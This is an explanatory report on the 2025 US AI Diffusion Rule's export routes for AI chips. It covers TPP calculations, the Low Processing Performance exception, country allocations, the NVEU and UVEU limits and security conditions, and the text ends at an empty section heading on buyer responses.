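# Universal and National Validated End Users and the Low Processing Performance exception in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

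## What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled and how chips could be exported under it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that required a government license to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on January 15, 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule also included several ways to ship without a license. Universal Validated End User (UVEU) and National Validated End User (NVEU) status were standing authorizations for companies that equip data centers, and Low Processing Performance (LPP) was an exception for small orders. BIS never enforced the rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally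 rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

An export license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The seller applies, identifying the goods and the buyer, and waits for a decision. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying. The rule also covered reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites public comments afterwards. US export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

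### How BIS measured a chip

BIS needed one unit of computing power, both to decide which chips to control and to add up the chips in an order. The unit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the TOPS or FLOPS figure on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum over all of them. If it can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

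Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, has a TPP of 15,824. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* derives the chip's peak rate from its hardware. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, the circuits that do this arithmetic, and each completes 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, that makes about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 989 trillion operations, since datasheets count each one as two. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives the TPP.

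NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, that figure assumes sparsity, and the figure without it is half as large. Sparsity is a mode in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips the work on them. BIS specified the dense figure, which excludes sparsity. Anyone who multiplies the datasheet number by 16 gets a TPP of about 31,700 and concludes that every limit in the rule had room for half as many H100s as it did. The choice of precision hardly matters because, in Lockwood's figures, the dense rate doubles at 8 bits, which cancels the halved bit length.

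Dividing a TPP figure by 15,824 therefore converts it to H100 equivalents, which are easier to picture than hundreds of millions of TPP.

The rule's chip controls covered chips in export classification 3A090.a and computers that contain them. A chip belongs in that classification if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with modern non-planar transistors. The density test covers smaller chips with high computing power for their size. For example, a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets it if the relevant area is about 270 square millimeters or less. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, fall outside the classification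 if their TPP is below 4,800. For those at or above 4,800, a separate exception let sellers ship them almost anywhere.

### From listed countries to the whole world

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license to export advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to other destinations of concern, and to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies took delivery. Sellers could still ship H100s to Polish or Brazilian buyers without a license. The January 2025 rule required a license for every destination unless an exception applied.

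The requirement also covered chips made abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the H100, for example, and US controls apply to such chips because they are designed and produced with American technology. BIS had previously limited this "foreign direct product" jurisdiction over advanced chips to certain destinations and companies of concern, but the rule extended it worldwide.

Diversion was one of BIS's two main reasons for a worldwide license requirement. Press and other public reports that BIS considered credible had identified Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. In the rule, BIS did not name the companies or estimate how many chips they had bought. A worldwide requirement would at least let the government see where the chips were going and who was using them.

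The other reason was scale, which was a new argument. Earlier controls assumed that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service. In 2025 BIS turned to what large numbers of chips could do in places that had previously given it little cause for concern. Training the most capable AI models takes large clusters of advanced chips, and BIS expected those models to make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It wanted the clusters that could train them to be in places with a low risk of theft or misuse. The rule therefore focused on quantity, because a thousand chips in a moderate-risk country were acceptable but a hundred thousand might not be.

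The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave reasons for restraint. It reasoned that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and that American developers might need to build clusters abroad to keep their lead. BIS put no new restriction on using a model over the internet through an application or a programming interface. A company in São Paulo, for example, could keep querying an American model regardless of chip shipments to Brazil.

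The rule also controlled AI models. Under a new classification, 4E091, BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running continuously at its theoretical 16-bit peak would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs fall well short of that peak. BIS exempted models with published weights and closed models no more capable than the best published one, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. The classification also affected chip exports, because BIS barred validated end users from training a controlled model outside a short list of trusted destinations without its permission.

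### Three groups of destinations

How hard it was to obtain chips depended mostly on the destination. BIS named 18 foreign destinations, which this report groups with the United States as "allied destinations". Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria: the government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The second criterion is largely a matter of judgment, and BIS did not publish country-by-country assessments.

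The rule changed nothing for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS would still presume that it should deny an application to export there.

All other countries were middle destinations. This group was the most varied and included Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil. Commentators soon numbered the groups as tiers 1, 2 and 3, though BIS did not use the word "tier". *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, counts 19 low-risk destinations (including the United States) and 25 embargoed ones, with all others in the middle tier.

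Which of the three country groups a data center fell under depended on where its company was headquartered as well as where it was located. A data center in Germany whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in China was subject to the rules for China.

The rule changed little for companies headquartered in allied destinations. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let them receive advanced chips there in any quantity without a license. The buyer signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies outside the allied group or rent them to such companies for training a 4E091 model. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only when the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

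### One order, several routes

Suppose a cloud company based in Poland wants 10,000 H100s for a data center in Warsaw. The order comes to 158,240,000 TPP. A German company could have bought the same chips for a site in Frankfurt under AIA, and the order would have been too small to report. Because the Polish company is in a middle destination, it cannot use AIA and needs another authorization.

The LPP exception was the easiest route, but the order was far too big for it. The exception covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, which BIS considered well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. If the company had wanted 1,000 chips, the seller could have collected a certificate from it, notified BIS and shipped them.

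To export the full 10,000 chips, the seller could apply for an ordinary license and attach the purchase order. BIS would presume approval as long as Poland had not used up its country allocation, the total BIS was prepared to license to each middle destination from 2025 to 2027. The default allocation was 790 million TPP. This order would use just over a fifth of it, so five orders of this size from any buyers in Poland would slightly exceed the allocation, and BIS's policy was to deny licenses beyond that limit.

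This gives a large buyer a reason to leave the shared pool, which it could do by obtaining NVEU status. The Polish company, as the owner of the chips, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for authorization to receive them in Poland. If BIS approves, sellers can ship to the company without individual licenses, up to a limit that belongs to that company in that country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a "company ABC". Until ABC becomes an NVEU, every chip licensed to it counts against the host country's allocation. After that, its chips count against its own allocation instead, which in the Polish case would leave more of the country's allocation for other buyers in Poland.

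The last route is for the Polish company to rent the chips instead of buying them. A cloud provider based in the United States or another allied destination could apply for UVEU status, a single authorization to equip its own data centers anywhere except embargoed destinations. It could then install 10,000 H100s in Warsaw and rent them to the Polish company for most purposes other than training a 4E091 model. These chips would not count against Poland's allocation either, though the provider could place no more than 7 percent of its total computing power in any one middle destination. BIS had created both kinds of validated end user by splitting a data-center program that it opened in October 2024.

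Some chips would enter Poland only to be re-exported, for example inside finished servers. BIS wrote another exception for these chips, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). It let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store such products, provided the products were ultimately bound for customers outside the embargoed destinations. ACM shipments did not count against a country's allocation. The companies could not use the chips to train AI models.

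### The timetable

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, also the deadline for public comments, because BIS wanted to give the industry time to study the rule and respond to it. Goods already on their way to a port or a buyer on May 15 could complete the journey under the old terms if they arrived by June 16. The new exceptions and authorizations were available immediately, so companies could use them before the license requirement applied.

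BIS gave validated end users longer to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the security guidelines, which covered the baseline security of chips and data, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and the vetting of personnel. The deadline was January 15, 2026, and applicants only had to certify that they would comply by then. On the original schedule, a company could therefore have gained validated status early in 2025 and filled a data center with chips months before those requirements applied.

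## How much computing power each route allowed

BIS capped the computing power that one buyer could receive in a calendar year under the LPP exception. The country allocation and the NVEU limit each capped the computing power installed at a given time. The UVEU limit was a percentage of the company's own computing power, so it had no fixed size.

| Route | What the limit covered | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents |
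|---|---|---|---|
| LPP | One buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | One middle destination, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| NVEU | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| UVEU | One company's chips worldwide | At most 7% in any one middle destination, 25% outside allied destinations and, for US companies, 50% outside the United States | Depends on the company's size |

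### Small orders under LPP

The limit of 26,900,000 TPP comes to 1,699 H100s, since 1,700 would exceed it by 800 TPP. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), claimed that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were within this limit but gave no figures. Orders within the limit could still be large. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and asked BIS to lower the limit.

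A seller could use the Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception only to export directly to the organization that would own the chips. Distributors could not use it, and it did not cover transfers within a country. A university in Chile could therefore order from an American seller under LPP but could not buy from a local reseller's stock. BIS also excluded buyers in embargoed destinations and any buyer with an ultimate parent headquartered in one.

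Before shipping, the seller had to collect a certificate in which the buyer acknowledged that the chips were being shipped under LPP, promised not to divert them to prohibited users or uses, and stated that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year. The seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days after the export. For any shipment above 3,200,000 TPP, about 202 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS before exporting. The buyer itself had to tell BIS if it reached its yearly limit.

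If a Brazilian company ordered 1,000 H100s from each of three suppliers, the second order would break the limit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted everything a buyer received from all sellers. Ordering through three subsidiaries would not help. The regulation defines the buyer as the ultimate parent that owns the chips, so all of its subsidiaries share one limit, even if they are in different countries. That definition is binding, although BIS's introduction to the rule used a looser one, "the entity that has ownership over the items", which might have let each subsidiary claim its own limit.

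A buyer could legally have received 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January. Companies with no common parent also had separate limits. Front companies that hid a common owner would have broken the rule, but BIS would have had to spot the connection, and its main evidence was certificates signed by the buyers. A buyer that kept each shipment to 202 H100s could have received its full yearly amount in nine shipments without any advance notice to BIS, which would have seen the certificates only afterwards.

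The certificate in the regulation also had a gap, because it covered only past deliveries. A buyer that had already received 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign it and then order 1,000 more. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said the buyer must also certify that the new order would not take it over the limit. Shipping the extra 1,000 would still have been unlawful, but a seller relying on the form alone might not have known.

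If another company was going to operate the chips, BIS let an owner headquartered in an allied destination count them against the operator's limit instead of its own. An American company that owned chips run by five unrelated operators in five countries could therefore use all five operators' yearly limits.

### The country allocation

The country allocation for ordinary licenses was about 49,900 H100s, the same for Iceland as for India. If a country's buyers used it up in the first year, they could expect no more of these licenses for the next two years.

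BIS called the allocation an installed base but planned to measure it by adding up the TPP it had licensed since the start of 2025. Chips already in the country did not count. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that chips later lost, broken, moved or resold would drop out of the total, but the paragraph of the regulation that sets the allocation does not include this.

Because BIS counted licenses instead of deliveries, speculative applications could use up allocation that other buyers needed. BIS reduced this risk by requiring a purchase order with each application and limiting most licenses to one year. BIS also planned to publish each country's running total on its website.

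If a government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips, BIS could raise its country's allocation by up to 100 percent, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, or just under 100,000 H100s. According to the White House, governments would align their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States in return. A company could help start the process by naming, in its license application, the foreign officials whom BIS should contact. BIS listed no countries with a higher allocation when it published the rule. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out, the rule gave middle destinations no path to allied status.

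The country allocation applied only to chips that needed an ordinary license, though commentators often described it as a cap of 50,000 chips per country. It did not count LPP orders, chips for validated end users, or chips below the control threshold; Rhodium Group gives Nvidia's less powerful H20 as an example of the latter. Ten separately owned buyers, each using its full LPP limit for three years, would have received 50,970 H100s, slightly more than the country's default allocation.

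### The NVEU limit

An NVEU's limit in each country rose on a published schedule:

| Period | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | About 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | About 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | About 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | About 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | About 120,000 |
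| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | About 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | About 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | About 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | About 320,000 |

Each figure is a running total. A company that had 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the following quarter to reach that quarter's limit of 120,000. Chips that failed or that the company sold stopped counting, so it could replace them with the same amount of computing power.

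The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the figures to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. It said it had analyzed how large such clusters were and how fast they would grow, but the rule gives only the resulting limits. If the limits trail the frontier by a year, the figure for early 2026 suggests that the Bureau expected a frontier cluster to have about 120,000 H100s in early 2025, and the 2027 figure suggests about 320,000 during 2026.

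The schedule restrained individual companies much more than countries. Several NVEUs could operate in one country, each with its own full limit, and one company could seek a separate authorization in each of several countries. In 2027, three NVEUs in the same country could have held a total of 960,000 H100s, about 19 times the default country allocation. At the start of 2025, though, a company that expected to be the only large buyer in its country had little to gain in quantity from NVEU status, because its limit would have been 40,000 H100s, while the country allocation was about 50,000.

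### The UVEU shares

Paragraph 6 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, the guidelines for validated end users, sets the UVEU shares. The shares are percentages of all the advanced computing power, measured in TPP, that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own.

An American company that owned one million H100 equivalents could place at most 500,000 outside the United States. Of those, at most 250,000 could be outside allied destinations, with no more than 70,000 in any one middle destination. A data center in Brazil would count toward all three limits. To place the full 250,000 in middle destinations, the company would need sites in at least four of them, because three could hold only 210,000. It could place another 250,000 in allied destinations abroad, such as Germany and Japan. A German company with the same amount of computing power would not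 face the 50 percent limit and could keep all of it in Germany.

Installing new chips raises the company's total as well as the amount in the host country. If a company owns *T* elsewhere and wants to install *x* in a middle destination where it has none, the limit is:

*x* ≤ 0.07 × (*T* + *x*), which gives *x* ≤ 0.075 × *T*

A cloud provider would therefore need about 133,000 H100 equivalents elsewhere to install the 10,000 H100s in Warsaw from the earlier example. Once it reached the 7 percent limit, it would have to add roughly 13 chips in other countries for each additional chip in Poland.

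The White House mentioned only the 7 percent share in its fact sheet and estimated that it would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". If that figure was for one country, a company would need almost 2.9 million H100 equivalents in total to place even 200,000 there. If it was for all middle destinations together, the 25 percent share would apply, and a total of 800,000 would be enough to place the same number.

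### Which status suited a smaller American company

The UVEU limits were percentages of a company's total computing power, so they allowed smaller companies less. An American cloud provider with 100,000 H100 equivalents could place 7,000 in any one middle destination as a UVEU, and 25,000 in all of them combined. As an NVEU, it could have had 40,000 in one country in early 2025 and 100,000 by the end of that year.

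The two limits are equal when 7 percent of the company's total matches the NVEU limit. This break-even size was about 571,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 (40,000 divided by 0.07), about 1.4 million by the end of 2025, and about 4.6 million in 2027. Any company below it could place more chips in a single country as an NVEU.

American and allied companies could apply for NVEU status, as could companies from middle destinations. Section 748.15(b)(2)(ii) allowed an NVEU to be headquartered in an allied or a middle destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's answers to common questions excluded only companies from embargoed destinations, while noting "certain limitations". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, presents NVEU status as the route for companies from middle destinations. Those companies needed it more because they could not become UVEUs.

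The choice also affected where a company could put the rest of its chips. BIS applied the 50, 25 and 7 percent shares only to companies with UVEU status. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the provider with 100,000 H100 equivalents could in principle have moved its whole stock to one middle destination as an NVEU, but it needed a separate authorization for each country. Holding both statuses would probably not have avoided the shares, because their wording covers all the advanced chips a UVEU owns, however it obtained them.

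An ordinary license might have been another option. Under § 742.6(b)(10), BIS would presume approval for companies headquartered in allied destinations, with no stated maximum quantity. The same section applies the country allocation to exports "to or within" middle destinations. An American company's data center in Brazil fits both provisions, so it is unclear whether the allocation would limit it. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests it would not, since the introduction ties the allocation to companies headquartered outside allied destinations.

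### What happened as chips improved

Because BIS set the limits in TPP, a buyer could get fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. CSIS converted the limits into two newer Nvidia products, the B200 and the GB300, using estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table uses its conversion rates, with rounded results:

| Limit | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPP, per year | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
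| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| NVEU, in 2027 | 320,000 | 141,000 | 84,400 |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. Extrapolating from that rate, CSIS also calculated that the country allocation would have covered only about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation.

As chips became more powerful, the limits would have allowed fewer of them but the same total computing power. CSIS describes this as the limits shrinking, but by BIS's measure, 13,200 GB300s do as much as 50,000 H100s. The main loss was relative, because a country with a fixed allocation would have fallen further behind companies elsewhere that kept adding computing power. Some buyers could also have ended up with less usable computing power. TPP is based on the bit length at which a chip scores highest, so a chip that scores highest at 4 bits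 counts against the limit at that score, even if its owner trains models at 8 or 16 bits and gets less out of it.

The effect was strongest for LPP and the country allocation, because neither had a scheduled increase. BIS planned to review the country allocation every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but only to set amounts for later years. The NVEU limit rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, and the GB300 has a little under four times the TPP of an H100, so an NVEU could have held more GB300s in 2027 than H100s in early 2025. UVEUs needed no adjustment, because buying better chips raised the total from which BIS calculated their shares.

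## Who could become a validated end user and on what conditions

The validated end user program began with companies in China and India that BIS had vetted in advance, such as Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin. On October 2, 2024, BIS added a category for data centers, which it described in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

BIS expected only ten applications. A company applied for one country at a time, and the host government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments with assurances that the chips would be used safely. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then examined the company's export record, customers and security plans. If the committee approved the application, BIS sent the company a letter setting conditions based on the risks of the case.

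When BIS split the program in January 2025, NVEU status kept much of the October design, including the separate authorization for each country. The main change was UVEU status, under which one approval covered almost the whole world and the host government had no formal part in the application. BIS set common conditions for both in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748. Conditions were later set case by case again. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration has applied many of the same controls and customer checks through bilateral deals and individual decisions.

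### How the two kinds of status differed

| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Company's headquarters | Allied destination | Allied or middle destination |
| Places covered | Everywhere except embargoed destinations | One country per authorization |
| Arrangement between governments | Not a condition of approval | A condition for companies from middle destinations, under Supplement No. 10 |
| Review | Several agencies, with a 30-day target | Several agencies, with no stated deadline |
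| Conditions for approval | Supplement No. 10 only | Supplement No. 10, plus others depending on the country |
| Customer lists | Not required | Required in the application and in regular reports |
| Public listing | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion | 180 days' notice before shipments to a new data center | New authorization for each new country |

The 30-day target ran from the date BIS received a complete application, and BIS qualified it with "as appropriate". An American cloud company could still use the target for planning, but a Brazilian applicant for NVEU status could not.

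The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was inconsistent about whether NVEU status required an arrangement between governments. Under § 748.15, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an NVEU. Under paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10, a company from a middle destination is eligible for NVEU status only if its own government has an arrangement with the United States. A Brazilian company would have been wise to assume that an arrangement was required. For an American company seeking NVEU status in Brazil, only the looser wording of § 748.15 applied. If either government later ended an arrangement, BIS could withdraw NVEU status and could also stop a UVEU from operating in the foreign country.

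BIS planned to list approved companies in the regulations so that sellers could check a buyer's status. A company could list its corporate address instead of the data center's location, and until BIS added it to the list, it could show sellers its approval letter. A government notice of January 29, *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), announced separate export filing codes for the two kinds of status.

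A UVEU could receive chips right away at the addresses in its application. For each data center it added later, it had to give BIS the physical address 180 days before any shipment. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could then require a license or add conditions, so its promise to impose no conditions beyond those in Supplement No. 10 applied only to the original approval.

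A failed application carried no formal penalty. The company could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

### Owners, operators and landlords

One company may own a data center's building, another may guard it, and others may own or operate the chips inside. BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for applying. If the owner could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies and obtain written assurances from them. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own authorization.

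Suppose an American cloud company installs its own chips in rented space at an Abu Dhabi data center. The United Arab Emirates was a middle destination. If the company runs the servers and the Emirati landlord supplies only the building, power and guards, the company applies for UVEU status and includes the landlord's signed certification. The landlord should not need validated end user status itself.

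Data-center VEUs could use their chips only at their "own facility". In the older program for China and India, BIS also allowed facilities over which the company had "effective control", but it left those words out for data centers. BIS discussed shared data centers at some length in its introduction to the rule, which suggests that it meant to allow rented space, but a cautious company would have asked BIS before using such space.

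The arrangement becomes harder if the Emirati company runs the servers. Section 748.15 requires the operator of a UVEU's chips to be a UVEU too, and a company headquartered in the Emirates cannot become one. Both companies would instead need NVEU status for the Emirates, and the Emirati company would also need an arrangement between its government and the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule required only that the owner and the operator each have "a VEU authorization", which might have allowed an American UVEU to work with an Emirati NVEU, but the regulation is stricter and is the binding text. It does not define an operator, so companies that divided the work of running the servers would have had to ask BIS which of them counted as an operator.

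### Ties to embargoed destinations

BIS rarely explained the individual conditions in Supplement No. 10, but most have a clear purpose. Several were meant to stop a hostile government from getting access to chips through the company's owners, partners or suppliers.

The strictest condition was a ban on ties to "military end users" and "military-intelligence end users", terms that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took from its existing controls. BIS counted research agreements and joint activities as ties. The ban covered the applicant, its parents and subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional capacities. A partnership with a university could therefore have disqualified an applicant if the university met either definition.

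The company also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in embargoed destinations. It had to follow US restrictions on outbound investment as if it were a US company.

BIS required a validated end user to disclose joint ventures with companies from embargoed destinations, though it did not ban them, and to disclose investments and loans from those companies. A company listed on a stock exchange in an allied destination could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower figure is $1 million. A cloud company worth $1 trillion would therefore have had to report a Chinese investor with 0.0001 percent of its shares, if it could identify the investor.

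BIS judged a company's ownership partly by the criteria the US government applies to contractors handling classified information. It also considered the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its executives and owners, and any record of unauthorized technology transfers.

### Limits on moving and using the chips

A validated end user could not pass advanced chips to companies from embargoed destinations, people working for sanctioned parties, or anyone at high risk of diverting them. It could move chips between its own authorized sites but needed separate permission to transfer them to anyone else.

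An NVEU applicant had to explain how it would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring ping times, the time a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server and return. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine with a ping time of one millisecond or less must be within 150 kilometers of the server. In a small country the machine could still be just across the border, but such a ping time to a server in Abu Dhabi would easily rule out China.

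Validated end users needed BIS's permission to train 4E091 models outside allied destinations, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those destinations. They could still rent out chips for inference (running a finished model). BIS said it would prohibit that only if it placed equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States.

The rule allowed fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, with up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, the limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 29 days on 10,000 H100s at their theoretical peak. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁶ operations could have been fine-tuned with another 2 × 10²⁶, twice the threshold for a new model. BIS did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning would share one allowance.

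The storage rules made this allowance less useful to companies from middle destinations. A validated end user could store the weights of a 4E091 model in an allied destination, but in a middle destination it could store them only in a secure facility that a company from an allied destination owned or operated. A Brazilian NVEU running its own data center in Brazil could not have stored the weights there, so it could hardly have fine-tuned the model there. None of the conditions applied to the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

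BIS also required the company to prevent certain uses of its chips, including by customers. The company could not allow work for the military or intelligence services of embargoed destinations, or for any others that BIS named, or uses that enabled human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data. The company had to keep checking its customers, but BIS did not specify how a cloud provider should detect, for example, a censorship system running on rented servers.

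### Chip counts and loss of status

Every February 1 and August 1, a validated end user had to send BIS a count of its advanced chips by facility, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. It also had to account for chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. BIS could compare these counts with sellers' shipments and use them to check the NVEU limits and the UVEU shares.

Read literally, one item in the list of required information covers installed chips only in allied destinations, where BIS was least worried about diversion. This was probably a drafting error, since the next item covers total computing power everywhere except embargoed destinations.

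Under § 748.15, companies also had to file separate reports by January 15 and July 15 on which chips they had received and when. NVEUs had to list their current customers as well. The October 2024 program had required every validated data center to list its customers and describe how they used its computing power. In January 2025 BIS dropped the description requirement for everyone and the list requirement for UVEUs, so it would have known less about the customers of the companies with the widest geographic reach.

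Companies had to keep records for five years, open their records and facilities to BIS audits, and report any condition they failed to meet. BIS could revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide, and could also deny it export licenses. A serious failure at one site could therefore have stopped license-free shipments to all of a UVEU's data centers in middle destinations.

### The security baseline

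The security conditions were mainly meant to keep the chips in place and to prevent model weights from being copied. Most of the detail is in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10, the three with a deadline of January 15, 2026. The conditions on ownership, shipping and disposal had no such delay.

Paragraph 14 used FedRAMP High, a set of US government requirements for cloud services, as its baseline. According to Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), the government designed FedRAMP High for its most sensitive unclassified data, not for commercial data. Its measures come from NIST 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and BIS added nine more from the same catalog. An outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. BIS accepted only assessors that the FedRAMP office recognized and that had already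 certified a cloud provider at the High level.

The building had to meet parts of a Defense Department construction standard, and the core server areas could not have windows. The company needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a system that detected intruders at the perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes. It also needed software and hardware to detect and defeat tampering, and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. That plan would have mattered most if relations with the host government broke down.

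Paragraph 15, on cybersecurity for AI, required the company to log how customers used its systems, which would help it investigate misuse. The company also had to keep the weights of 4E091 models on dedicated devices that no other organization used, so that an intruder could not reach them through another customer's data.

The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to those weights. It had to work out the rate needed for legitimate use, monitor the flow and block anything faster. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface that it had checked for this kind of attack.

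Many interfaces would have met that test. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so copying the whole model in that time takes only:

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is about half a megabit per second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection. A busy service for running the model might have needed to send data faster, and would then have had to use the narrow interface. The rate limit would have slowed a thief down and given the company more time to notice, but a patient thief could still have taken part of the model.

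Chips can also disappear before they reach the data center or after they leave it. The company had to agree on a shipping plan with the supplier, track who held the chips at each stage, and inspect them on arrival. It had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. When it retired chips, it had to wipe and dispose of them in a way that others could verify. Otherwise, old chips could have reached a prohibited buyer, or increased another company's computing power without counting toward that company's limit.

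Paragraph 18 required the company to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center. It was supposed to exclude anyone who had ever worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed destination. Someone who had worked for a private company from such a destination could still be hired after extra checks for continuing ties. The company also needed a program for detecting insider threats, because an employee with legitimate access could get past many of the other defenses.

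BIS did not specify how capable an attacker this baseline was meant to stop, so the baseline is hard to place on an independent scale. RAND, a research organization, has studied how to protect model weights from a range of attackers, and its later study of the techniques and know-how behind AI models defined five levels of security, each matched to a level of attacker capability. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that data centers for training frontier models must expect both capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders. BIS had measures against both, but those measures do not establish that a data center could withstand a determined intelligence service.

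NIST has since drafted guidance specifically for AI data centers. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by the data center's operator, its customers and the owners of the models. BIS had put most of that responsibility on the company that owned the chips.

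## The objections, the defense and the rescission

Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, the main chip and technology trade associations and the European Commission all objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. In *The Trump Administration Can Avoid a Strategic Misstep in the Global AI Race* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the strict security conditions and drop the limits on quantity. The rule's defenders included the officials who wrote it, the researcher Lennart Heim at RAND, and the AI developer Anthropic.

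BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how buyers would have responded to it. Later events can provide only indirect evidence about some of each side's assumptions.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

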